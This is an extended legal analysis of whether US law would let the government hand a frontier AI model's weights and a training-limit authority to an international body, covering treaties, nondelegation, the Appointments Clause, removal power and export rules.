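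Staff are the easiest part to transfer. Agencies can already lend federal employees to an international organization that the United States belongs to for up to five years, and the President can allow three more. The AI company's researchers are not federal employees, so the government would have to hire them before lending them, or the international body could recruit them directly.

Procurement rules would not cover what the body buys for itself, since it is not a federal agency. If the Pentagon bought chips on its behalf, the Pentagon would ordinarily have to hold a competition. That requirement has an exception for purchases where an international agreement requires a different procedure, so a carefully drafted treaty might be enough to avoid it.

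Export law is a bigger obstacle. If the transfer clause is only a promise, the export statutes continue to apply. A clause that transfers the assets immediately would be newer than those statutes and might override them, but judges are reluctant to find that a treaty has repealed a statute it doesn't mention. Even if the clause passed title to a file in Virginia, sending a copy to Japan would be a separate act, to which the export statutes might still apply.

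### If Congress changes its mind

Treaties and federal statutes have equal rank in American law, so when a self-executing treaty conflicts with a statute, the later one prevails. Lawyers call this the last-in-time rule. Courts try to read the two consistently, but if Congress clearly intends to break a treaty, they will apply the statute.

Courts must treat a treaty as subject to any law Congress passes to enforce, change or repeal it, according to the summary of the Chae Chan Ping case in Open Casebook's *22 Landmark Decisions*. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer living in San Francisco, visited China in 1887 with a certificate allowing him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates a week before his ship came back. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld the new law although it contradicted treaties with China.

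The rule is less reliable when a later treaty conflicts with an earlier statute. The best example of the treaty prevailing is *Cook v. United States* (1933), about the seizure of a British ship carrying liquor during Prohibition. The Supreme Court held that a 1924 treaty had displaced part of a 1922 tariff law. But Congress had re-enacted that part in 1930, so the statute was arguably the later of the two. The commentary reproduced on FindLaw suggests that Prohibition's unpopularity and a wish to avoid a diplomatic dispute influenced the judges. A partner therefore can't safely assume that a new treaty would override every earlier American law that conflicts with it.

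Suppose Germany has paid its first contribution and is waiting for the weights. Congress then forbids the transfer in a spending bill, and the President signs it. The United States has broken the agreement, and Germany can protest, withhold its next payment, or go to arbitration if the agreement provides for it, but it cannot get the weights through an American court. Like the ICJ's judgment in *Medellín*, an arbitration award would not be enforceable domestic law by itself, and the later statute would override even a treaty that expressly made awards enforceable.

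Germany's position is better after the transfer. The Supreme Court compared ending a treaty to repealing a law, which affects only future transactions, so repeal alone would not take back title that had already passed. A sensible partner would therefore refuse to pay much before delivery. It would also prefer a multi-year appropriation to an annual one, because opponents would have to pass a bill to cancel money already appropriated, but could stop annual payments without passing anything.

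### What an implementing statute would have to contain

An implementing statute is open to repeal too, but it removes obstacles that the treaty can't. For the test case it would need at least these provisions:

| Provision | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|
| Power to condemn the listed assets, stating whether the company must delete its copies | No existing condemnation law seems to fit an AI company |
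| Power to convey the assets to the body by name, including copies of the weights | The dispute over whether a treaty alone can dispose of federal property |
| Money for compensation, and several years of contributions | A treaty cannot appropriate funds |
| Approval of membership and of any limit on military models | The law against committing to arms limits without a treaty or further legislation |
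| A training limit that names whom it binds, with penalties | A treaty cannot create crimes, and courts want clear words before they apply such a law to minor local conduct |
| Offences covering theft, leaks and sabotage at the body | Laws protecting government property stop applying when title passes |
| Secondment rights for the company's former staff | Existing rules cover only federal employees |
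| Procurement rules for agencies that buy on the body's behalf | The duty to hold a competition |
| Export and secrecy exemptions that name the laws they override | Courts' reluctance to infer a repeal |
| Permission for the body to use the company's American patents | The existing law covers only use by or for the United States |
| Any exemption from tariffs or taxes | The House's claim to control revenue |
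| A rule on which of the body's later decisions take effect at home, and how | *Medellín*, under which an international ruling is not automatically domestic law |

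## How much decision-making may Congress cede to an international body?

The implementing statute must specify which of the international body's later decisions take effect in the United States. Congress can probably let the body run the models it owns and spend the money Congress gives it. It would be much riskier to let the body write rules that bind American companies without further action by an American official.

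To act without a new statute, a President would have to show that Congress had already given him the powers he needed. He might point to the Defense Production Act or to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, but neither is likely to be enough. The major questions doctrine helps courts decide which powers an existing statute delegates, while the nondelegation doctrine limits what Congress may delegate at all.

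### The intelligible principle test

Congress may not hand its legislative power to another branch. But it can't foresee every detail, so the Supreme Court lets it give an agency discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", a standard that guides the agency and that courts can use to review its decisions. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax". The Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. One let the President approve codes of conduct for whole industries and gave him almost no standard for deciding which to approve.

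The comment discusses the most recent failed challenge. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate, and there is no maximum in the statute. A private non-profit company runs the fund and estimates how much money the fund needs. The challengers argued that Congress had given its power to the FCC, and that the FCC had given it to the company.

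The Supreme Court rejected both claims by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Kagan found that Congress had described whom the fund should help and with what services, and had let the FCC raise only enough money to provide them. The company gave non-binding advice, and the FCC made every decision.

Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. SCOTUSblog reports that he thought the statute was closer to a "blank check" and suggested that courts look beyond the intelligible principle test. Even under the present test, Congress must give more guidance when it delegates a greater power. A post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment predicts that lower courts will develop that idea. Control over the largest AI training runs is a very great power, so Congress would be wise to give more guidance than it gave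 the FCC.

Courts accept vaguer standards in foreign affairs. In 1934 Congress let President Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The government then prosecuted the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation for conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld the law, explaining that Congress must often allow the President more discretion in foreign affairs than it could in purely domestic matters.

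That extra freedom helps the international body less than it helps the President, because the Court tied it to the President's own role in foreign relations. The Constitution gives a nine-state organization no such role. A limit on what a company in California may train is also largely a domestic rule, even if a treaty requires it.

### Rules written outside the government

The Court has been stricter when Congress gives power to private people. Under a 1935 law, the producers of two thirds of the country's coal could set maximum hours for the entire industry by agreeing with representatives of most of the miners. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because private people could bind competitors whose interests differed from theirs. In 1940 the Court upheld a revised law under which coal producers proposed minimum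 prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

An AI company would compare the international body to the coal producers, because the partner states have their own AI firms and chipmakers to protect and American voters can't remove those states' representatives. The government would answer that states acting under a treaty are not business rivals, and that the United States has most of the votes. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule for private delegates extends to organizations of states. The dispute would matter little if an American agency reviewed the body's proposals and could refuse them, since the 1940 coal law and the FCC's fund both worked roughly that way.

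### The methyl bromide case

The closest ruling on whether an international body can make American law concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phase out such chemicals. The Senate approved it in 1988, and Congress wrote its terms into the Clean Air Act in 1990. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for whatever the parties "decide to permit" for uses they agreed were critical.

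The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the parties in February 2003 to exempt about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. They deadlocked that November, but when they met again in March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tons. Of that, 7,659 tons could be new production and consumption, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties also said each country should take account of its available stocks. They had agreed earlier that new production was acceptable only if stocks were inadequate and users had done everything feasible to reduce their needs.

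The EPA then authorized all 7,659 tons. It did not subtract existing stocks, which seem to have been at least as large as the American allowance, and it let non-critical users draw on them too. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. The Clean Air Act permits exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and NRDC said the EPA had violated the parties' decisions.

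In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC. Judge Randolph held that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, he reasoned, Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body, or would have allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature or the Senate's consent. Judges try to read statutes to avoid serious constitutional doubts, so he preferred to treat the decisions as political commitments between governments.

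Randolph gave other reasons for that reading. Nothing in the Protocol suggested that later decisions would bind domestic courts. It contained only an "agreement to agree", which courts usually won't enforce in an ordinary contract. The parties had also met again after the EPA's rule took effect, and none of them had used the Protocol's procedure for dealing with violations. Randolph imagined a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and a later meeting where the three countries' representatives agreed on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. He wrote that nobody would say their agreement had made American law.

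The ruling is narrower than its constitutional language. Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that the court had not decided what happens when a treaty commits the United States to obey a tribunal. A journal note named after the case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), classifies the remarks on delegation as dicta, which do not bind later courts. Congress had also never clearly made the decisions binding. If it had, Randolph would have found it much harder to avoid the constitutional question.

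Congress has sometimes come close to ceding decisions to an international body. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include later "adjustments", which the parties can adopt without a new ratification. Both sides in the NRDC case agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments. Congress was more cautious about methyl bromide, telling the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". If the parties later sped up the phase-out, American users would not be bound until Congress acted.

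Federal drug law goes further. The United States belongs to an older drug treaty under which a UN commission can vote to add substances to the treaty's list of controlled drugs. When such a vote obliges the United States to control a drug, section 811(d)(1) of the Controlled Substances Act requires the Attorney General to do so without making the usual scientific findings. The Attorney General chooses which American schedule the drug goes on but can't leave it uncontrolled. People can then go to prison for selling it. *The Controlled Substances Act* (2023), a law review essay, argues that this section is unconstitutional. The section remains in force, however, and is probably the best precedent for an international limit on AI training with criminal penalties.

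### The scholars' disagreement

Judge Randolph cited two law professors, Julian Ku and Edward Swaine, as evidence that the question was open. In *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations* (2000), Ku saw a structural problem, and so did Curtis Bradley in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003). Their case runs roughly as follows:

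1. The Constitution gives federal power to particular institutions so that Americans can hold somebody responsible for using it.
2. If an international body's decision takes effect in the United States by itself, nobody who answers to American voters has made the final choice.
3. The body can also develop obligations well beyond what the Senate or Congress originally approved.
4. Courts should therefore presume that its decisions have no domestic effect until an American institution adopts them.

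The conclusion is moderate, because the United States could still join the organization and be bound by international law to obey it. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, adds that international delegations are worse than domestic ones in that the delegate is harder to keep faithful to the people who gave it power and is further from any electorate.

Swaine's *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004) argued that delegations to international bodies are largely compatible with the Constitution. He thought the usual nondelegation rule too weak to forbid most of them, and he questioned the objection that they upset the Constitution's structure. The Constitution divides power among three branches, and between the states and the federal government, partly to keep any one of them from holding too much. Delegating to an international body moves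 some power out of Washington, so it can serve the same purpose. He accepted that some delegations remain problematic.

Ku and Bradley are mainly concerned with power that American voters cannot control, whereas Swaine is also concerned with power concentrated in one place. Both sides could object to Forethought's plan. It partly fits Swaine's argument, because eight other states would check what an American President could do with the model. But the same body would build the most advanced models and decide whether anyone else could build one, which would give one organization a great deal of power.

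### What existing statutes allow

The major questions doctrine comes from cases about domestic agencies. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the government argued that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules let it cancel $430 billion of debt. The Supreme Court said that Congress would have used clear language to grant a power of that size. For similar reasons, the Court had blocked an eviction ban in 2021 that had an economic impact of nearly $50 billion. The $260 billion gift of assets in the earlier hypothetical would be well within that range.

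In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Act lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the importation of foreign property, and he argued that this included taxing it. Six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

The six justices gave different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts had a majority for an ordinary reading of the text. It lists nine things a President may do, and raising revenue is not among them. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of his opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought normal methods of interpretation were enough.

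Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He wrote that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. In his view, Congress usually means to give the President broad discretion in national security and foreign policy, so courts should read those statutes as written, without demanding extra clarity. He counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, made up of the three dissenters and three others who, in his view, don't recognize it. He considered the question open for future cases.

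Roberts replied that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose tariffs in peacetime, and he did not decide the question for other foreign affairs powers. Gorsuch would relax the doctrine where the President has some constitutional power of his own over the subject. Under that approach, courts might apply the doctrine less strictly to military cooperation around an AI model. They probably would not do so for giving away federal property, because the President depends on Congress for that power, as he does for tariffs.

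Kavanaugh's count is less useful to a President than it appears, because three of his six justices had just read IEEPA narrowly by other means and might well do so again. *Major Questions About International Agreements*, a law review article, examines how the two doctrines could put American commitments abroad at risk. Agreements that rest on an old, general statute seem especially vulnerable.

IEEPA fits the test case badly in any event. It covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the threat must come largely from abroad. The government could argue that the AI company's foreign investors and the danger of foreign misuse meet these requirements, but it would still be using a sanctions law to create a permanent licensing system for American research.

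The Defense Production Act is not a much better basis for a training limit. Under its allocation power, the President could perhaps direct scarce chips to an allied defence project. But before he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, Congress requires him to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. A training limit meant to prevent dangerous models has little to do with a shortage of chips.

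President Biden's 2023 AI order shows how far an administration has gone with these laws. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, and it told the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules under IEEPA for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Neither measure required anyone to get permission to train a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

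Even if the President had the necessary powers, he could not simply pass them on to the international body. The Defense Production Act lets him delegate to officers and agencies of the US government. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency may not let outsiders make its decisions unless Congress has clearly allowed it. The outsiders in that case were American state regulators, and a court would be unlikely to be more lenient about a foreign-controlled board.

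### Training limits on private companies

A new statute would avoid the major questions problem if it were clear enough. The training limit would then be the hardest part of the test case to defend under the nondelegation doctrine, because it restricts what private companies may do with their own property. Justice Thomas would confine the doctrine to rules of this kind, which set the conditions for taking away life, liberty or property. He lists the disposal of federal property among the powers Congress may delegate freely. No other justice joined his opinion in the tariff case, but it suggests that even a judge who is strict about delegation might accept the gift of the weights and reject the training limit.

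Congress could write the limit in several ways:

| Form of the limit | Who really decides | Nondelegation risk |
|---|---|---|
| Congress puts 10^27 operations in the statute | Congress | None, but only a new law can change the figure |
| An American agency sets the limit after receiving the body's advice | The agency | Low, if the statute gives it a standard |
| An agency must adopt whatever limit the body sets | The body | Serious, with drug law as the nearest precedent |
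| The body's vote binds companies at once | The body | Highest |

The voting rules complicate the last two forms. If changing the threshold takes only a simple majority, the United States can change it alone with its 52% of the vote. The American delegate could then tighten a rule for American companies without Congress or any foreign state agreeing. A court might see this as a delegation to the President, so the statute would need a standard for how the delegate votes.

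The opposite problem arises if approving a training run counts as a major decision, which needs the support of six of the nine founders. Four partner states could then stop an American company from training a model in its own data centre in the United States, even if Congress, the President and the responsible agency all wanted the run to go ahead. Neither *Curtiss-Wright* nor *Consumers' Research* supports giving outsiders such a veto. Congress could reduce the risk by letting an American agency make the final decision, but the United States might then break its promise to the partners whenever the agency disagreed with them.

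An expiry date would also help. In the tariff case, Gorsuch warned that Congress finds it nearly impossible to take back a power it has given the President, because he can veto the repeal. Here, a repeal could also breach an agreement with eight allies.

### Releasing the body's own models

A model's owner usually decides whether to release it. OpenAI does not make law when it holds a model back, and the World Bank does not make American law when it refuses a loan, even though part of its capital came from the United States. Once title has validly passed, the international body can therefore decide by six votes out of nine whether to publish the model's weights, and the nondelegation doctrine does little to limit that decision.

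The answer is less clear if the United States keeps title and gives the body only the right to decide. The body would then be managing federal property, a task Congress can delegate at least to its own officials. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Secretary of Agriculture make rules for the national forests, with criminal penalties for people who broke them. A body with a foreign majority is very different from a federal official, so the statute should state the purpose of the release decisions and reserve any uses that the United States won't share.

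The training limit could also make a refusal to release a model look to a court more like regulation than an owner's choice. If nobody else may build a comparable model, the refusal determines what every American business can use. A court would be more likely to accept the refusal if companies could still apply to an American agency for permission to train their own.

### Spending

Congress can pay an international organization a lump sum and let the organization decide how to spend it, as it does with the United Nations. It can probably also approve several years of payments without fixing every figure. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to uphold the funding of an agency whose director decides how much it needs each year, up to a cap. The Court required only that the law identify a source of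 public money and the purposes for which the agency may spend it.

A cap would also be important for contributions to the international body. In the earlier invented example, the body costs $40 billion a year and the American share is $20.8 billion. If the board doubled the budget, the share would rise to $41.6 billion. If a statute promised to pay whatever the board assessed, a challenger would compare it to the blank check that Gorsuch complained about. If Congress capped the contribution at $25 billion, the board could still plan ahead, but it would have to ask Congress for anything more.

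Charging American companies would be harder. If the body collected a fee for every training run it approved and spent the money on its own research, the fee would look much like a tax, and the President could not use IEEPA to impose it after *Learning Resources*. Congress could authorize the fee by statute, preferably with a maximum rate, and have an American agency set and collect it, much as the FCC does for the Universal Service Fund.

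## May officials the President did not appoint direct the project?

Even if the nondelegation doctrine allows Congress to give away this much power, the Appointments Clause of the Constitution limits who may hold it. Someone who holds significant power under federal law in a lasting post is an officer of the United States, and the clause allows only a few ways of appointing one. In the test case, the international body directs the project, and its board of nine states would choose a director, who might well be British or Japanese. The clause does not let such a board appoint officers.

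The international body's director could probably run a laboratory that the body owns and staffs. He probably could not command federal employees or decide what an American company may train, unless an American officer made the final decisions. The legal test for who is an officer is settled, but no court has applied it to the head of an international organization.

### Who counts as an officer

Under the Appointments Clause, the President nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Congress may give the power to appoint "inferior" officers to the President alone, a court or the head of a department. The clause does not cover ordinary federal employees.

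The modern test comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Congress had let its own leaders choose four of the six voting members of a commission created to enforce the campaign finance laws. The Supreme Court held that anyone "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer, so these commissioners could not enforce the law. *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) held that the judges who hear cases inside the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers too, because they held continuing posts created by statute and had real power over the hearings. The agency's staff had picked the judge in Raymond Lucia's case, so he got a new hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* lists making rules and enforcing the law as other kinds of significant authority, and notes that the Court hasn't decided whether awarding grants or contracts is one.

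Under *Edmond v. United States* (1997), an inferior officer is someone whose work principal officers direct and supervise at some level. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, who could cancel a patent without review by anyone above them in the executive branch. The Court held that inferior officers can't make final decisions without such review, and it let the director of the Patent Office review the judges' rulings. An international board whose decisions no American official can change would be even less supervised.

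The fullest account of the test is the Justice Department's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007), written by its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. A post is a federal office if it has two features:

- The law gives the holder part of the federal government's sovereign power. Usually this means power to bind the government or private people, but it includes representing the country abroad and commanding troops.
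- The post is continuing. It is either permanent or, if temporary, more than a brief or incidental job for one particular person.

Advisers with no legal authority, typical contractors and state officials are not federal officers. But the Office of Legal Counsel has warned that Congress could not avoid the Appointments Clause by hiring a contractor to supervise the Justice Department.

The director's post is plainly continuing, so the question is where his power comes from. He relies on the body's charter and its ownership of the machines when he tells its own engineers what to train, but he relies on American law when he refuses a Californian company permission to train a model and federal law punishes the company for going ahead.

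### Yoo's case against the weapons inspectors

The best-known argument that the clause restricts international officials concerns the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997. The Convention created an organization whose inspectors can visit chemical plants and, if another member demands it, almost any other site. Around 10,000 American sites might qualify for the routine visits. Yoo, in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998), argued that the inspections were constitutionally suspect:

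1. Under *Buckley*, only an officer may exercise significant authority under federal law.
2. The inspectors would exercise such authority on American soil. They would choose the sites, question staff, take samples and read records. The bill then before Congress made it illegal to obstruct them, and a company could face penalties for what they found.
3. No American official would appoint them, give them orders or be able to dismiss them, and the bill gave no American official power to review their choice of sites.
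4. Voters who objected to an inspection would therefore have nobody to hold responsible, although the clause exists partly to make sure they do.

The Justice Department had disputed this view at a Senate hearing in 1996, arguing that the clause covers only people who already work for the federal government, which international inspectors don't. Yoo answered that Congress could then have avoided *Buckley* by giving the election commission's powers to a private campaign group. The department has since adopted his position on this point. Its 2007 opinion drops the requirement of federal employment and calls the earlier analysis inadequate.

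The reply can still be defended in a narrower form: international officials get their authority from a treaty and hold office in their own organization, so they have no share of the federal government's power. This is convincing for the head of the World Bank, who directs thousands of people in Washington without an appointment under Article II. It is much less convincing for an inspector whom an Act of Congress requires a company to admit. Yoo accepted that state police can help enforce federal law without a federal appointment, but they use powers that their own state gave them, whereas an international body has no police powers of its own in Virginia.

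Defenders of international officials also point to long practice. Under the Jay Treaty of 1794, a commission of five settled British and American claims over captured ships. Each government named two members, and those four agreed on the fifth or drew lots. The United States has taken part in many similar tribunals since. This practice is good evidence that foreigners may decide disputes to which the United States is a party. However, such tribunals usually deal with a limited set of claims, and their awards mostly cost a government money. An arbitrator resembles the doctor in *United States v. Germaine* (1879), who examined pensioners when the government called on him and was not an officer because his duties were occasional. A board that runs an AI project for years differs from both because its duties are continuous.

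The most practical reply is that the government can keep the final act for its own officers. Congress largely did this in the 1998 statute carrying out the Convention. An American agency must authorize any inspection in the United States, federal employees accompany the inspectors, and an owner who refuses entry can generally insist on a warrant. The President may also refuse an inspection that threatens national security, although the Convention gives members no such right.

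Yoo suggested two other remedies. The organization could contract with each plant for the right to enter, or Congress could bar prosecutors from using what the inspectors found. He also doubted that the clause covers everything a public body does. Enforcing criminal law is certainly a core government function, but running a railway, as Amtrak does, may not be. On that view, a company could agree to let the international body audit its training runs, and the body could run its own laboratory, but it could not police anyone who hadn't agreed.

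### The trade panels

This question reached the courts through trade disputes. When an American company complains that foreign rivals are selling subsidized or unfairly cheap goods, federal agencies can impose an extra duty on those goods. American judges normally review the agencies' decision. The 1988 free trade agreement with Canada let either side send such disputes to a five-member panel instead, and NAFTA extended the system to Mexico.

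Each of the two countries in a dispute chooses two panelists, and the countries agree on the fifth or draw lots to decide which of them chooses. The US Trade Representative appoints the American candidates, according to a court opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The panel applies the law of the importing country, so three Canadians could outvote two Americans on whether the US Commerce Department had followed American law. The panel can't impose or cancel a duty itself. It sends the case back to the department, which must then take action "not inconsistent with" the panel's decision. American courts can review the result only on constitutional grounds.

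Critics said the panelists were improperly appointed officers. The Congressional Research Service's *NAFTA Binational Panel System* (1998) reports that most of the constitutional scholars who had studied the plan disagreed. They compared the panels to earlier claims commissions. They also argued that panelists apply American law only because an international agreement adopts it, so the panelists' authority doesn't come from "the laws of the United States". The comparison is reasonable, since each panel hears one case and dissolves. The second argument is strained, because an Act of Congress obliged the Commerce Department to obey the panels.

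No court has said who was right. Opponents sued at least four times:

- A court dismissed the first suit in 1993 because the plaintiffs had filed it in the wrong court.
- American lumber producers sued in 1994, after a panel had twice sent back a finding that Canada subsidized its timber. They withdrew when the two governments opened talks.
- In 1997 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a case by a coalition that had never taken part in a panel and could not show that one had harmed its members.
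- The lumber producers tried again, but the same court dismissed their case on 12 December 2006. Harvard Law School's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Challenge to NAFTA* (2006) lists the Appointments Clause among their claims. Opinio Juris' *NAFTA Remains Constitutional* (2006) explains that no duties remained for anyone to dispute.

Congress made a ruling on the panels less likely by letting only parties to a panel case sue, and only in the D.C. Circuit. It also provided that if a court struck the panels down, the President could accept a panel's decision himself, and the agencies would have to carry it out. President Reagan accepted all such decisions in advance by executive order. A statute for the AI body could copy these precautions, although a court might doubt that a President who accepts every decision in advance is really making those decisions.

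The government should not assume that a challenge to the AI body would fail in the same way. If the body refused a company permission to train a model, the company would have an obvious injury, and the refusal would still be in force when the judges heard the case.

### Foreign command of American troops

American soldiers have served under foreign commanders. In 1918 President Wilson agreed to put American forces in France under General Foch. In the 1990s some members of Congress tried to stop presidents from putting American forces under United Nations command. President Clinton vetoed a defence bill partly because it contained such a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Peacekeeping*.

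A later bill would have cut off money for American troops under UN control with a foreign commander, unless the President certified that national security required it and sent Congress a detailed report. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Placing of United States Armed Forces* (1996) concluded that the ban was unconstitutional even with this exception. In its view, the President, as commander in chief, alone chooses who exercises operational and tactical control of American forces, and Congress can't use its control of money to make that choice for him.

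The opinion deals with the Appointments Clause in a footnote, which states that foreign commanders would perform "specific military functions" at the President's request but would not hold federal offices. The only support it gives is a citation to an earlier memorandum. The day before issuing this opinion, the same office had completed another that treated federal employment as essential to being an officer, a view it abandoned in 2007. If the footnote relied on that view, it now needs another basis, most likely that command of a single mission is temporary.

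The opinion could help a President who wanted to put a military team under a British scientist for a particular allied project. It is a weak precedent for the test case, in which the direction would be permanent and mostly civilian. It also depends on the President's freedom to choose the commander. The report required by the bill was to cover, among other things, how far the United States could withdraw its troops at any time. A President who had given the international body title to the weights could not withdraw them in the same way.

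### Whom the President must be able to dismiss

The Appointments Clause doesn't mention dismissal, but the Supreme Court has linked the power to dismiss officials to the power to appoint them. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed the President to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump alleged none of these. Slaughter relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had upheld the same protection.

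The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to dismiss at will the subordinates who exercise it. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, as the FTC does by making rules, deciding cases and suing companies.

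The Court left open whether Congress can still protect inferior officers from removal without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, it upheld that protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, predicted chaos as lower courts tried to work out the limits. Law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad".

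*Slaughter* concerned an American agency, so it doesn't strictly apply to an organization outside the government. But if Congress can't protect an American commissioner from dismissal during a seven-year term, it is hard to see how it could give the same kind of power to a foreign director whom the President can't dismiss at all. The exception for the Federal Reserve would not help, because it rests on a history of national banks that goes back to the 1790s, and licences to train AI models have no such history.

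The ruling also affects what the United States can promise its partners. They might ask for an American official with a fixed term who would carry out the agreement whoever was President. Congress probably can't give them one now, at least for a senior post with power over private companies.

### Four ways to run the project

The voting rules reduce the appointments problem because the United States can block any decision, so the board cannot order anything the American delegate opposes. The delegate would be an officer, since he would represent the country abroad in a continuing post. The President could nominate him and the Senate confirm him, as they do for the American director at the International Monetary Fund, and the President could dismiss him at will.

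The partners' power is to block major decisions, which any four of them can do. The designs below differ mainly in the effect a block has inside the United States. Nobody has tested any of them in court for an AI project, so the assessments are inferences from the cases above.

| Design | Appointments risk | Ordinary decisions (52% is enough) | Major decisions (six founders of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
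| Foreign director over federal staff | High | The US controls the votes but not the daily orders | Four partners can halt the work of federal employees |
| US officer who must carry out the board's decisions | Moderate | Work as written | Work as written, if courts accept the partners' veto |
| US officer free to refuse | Low | Advice to the officer | Advice in American law, though perhaps binding internationally |
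| Body runs its own site with its own staff | Low, unless it regulates others | Work as written | Work as written |

Suppose the United States kept the project as a federal laboratory and the board put a Dutch scientist in charge. She would meet both parts of the 2007 test, because she would give orders to federal employees and commit federal money, and her post would be a continuing one. If a simple majority of the board could dismiss her, the American delegate could remove her alone, which would help but would not fix the defect in her appointment. Calling her a contractor would also be risky, given the example of the contractor who supervises the Justice Department.

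An American officer who had to carry out the board's decisions would be in the same position as the Commerce Department after a trade panel rules. Ordinary decisions would cause little trouble, because the President's delegate would have voted for them. The difficult case is one where four partners block a major decision that the President wants, such as a release. The government could cite *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the government require inspections at a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers who voted agreed. The Court reasoned that Congress may attach conditions to its own rules. A court might well accept a similar condition on what the government does with its own model. It would be less likely to accept one on a military use, where the President has powers that don't come from Congress.

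This design would also worry the partners, because after *Slaughter* a President who disliked the board's decision could dismiss the officer and look for a more cooperative one. The replacement would still have to obey the statute, but if he refused, someone would have to go to court to enforce it.

If the officer is free to refuse, the appointments objection almost disappears, because the board only advises and an accountable American decides. This is the obvious design for the training limit, and the 1998 chemical weapons statute is a model for it. But the two-thirds rule would no longer protect the partners within the United States. The President could release a model with only three other founders in favour, and the release would be valid under American law even if it broke the agreement. The partners would have to apply pressure in other ways, such as withholding their money or switching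 off the data centres on their own territory.

The fourth design fits the test case best, since the body is supposed to own the weights and the cluster anyway. The director would manage the body's property and employees, and both voting rules could operate as written. Federal employees on loan would follow the director's instructions but would bring no federal powers with them. If Congress refused to give up title, the body could perhaps run the laboratory as a contractor. A private contractor already manages Los Alamos, the government-owned nuclear weapons laboratory, under the Energy Department's supervision. But the department's supervision of the body would have to be real, and it would give the department a say that the voting rules don't provide for.

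The body would have only an owner's powers, even on its own site. Its director could dismiss an engineer who copied the weights, but only American police could arrest the engineer, and only an American officer could order a rival company to stop a training run.

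## Do secrecy and export laws allow the models to be shared?

Even if the international body owned the weights and its director could lawfully run the laboratory, American law might stop him from showing the model to most of his engineers. Secrecy rules limit who may see government information, and export rules limit who may receive sensitive technology.

Secrecy and export laws probably wouldn't stop a President who wanted the transfer. He controls most of the secrecy rules, though Congress set the rules for atomic secrets by statute. The export rules give his officials wide discretion to grant licences. The partner states might worry more about a later President, who could use the same discretion to end their access. Foreign users of two Anthropic models lost access that way in June 2026.

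### Can the government classify a company's model?

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general rules for classifying information. An authorized official may classify information if its disclosure could damage national security and it falls into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The information must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it.

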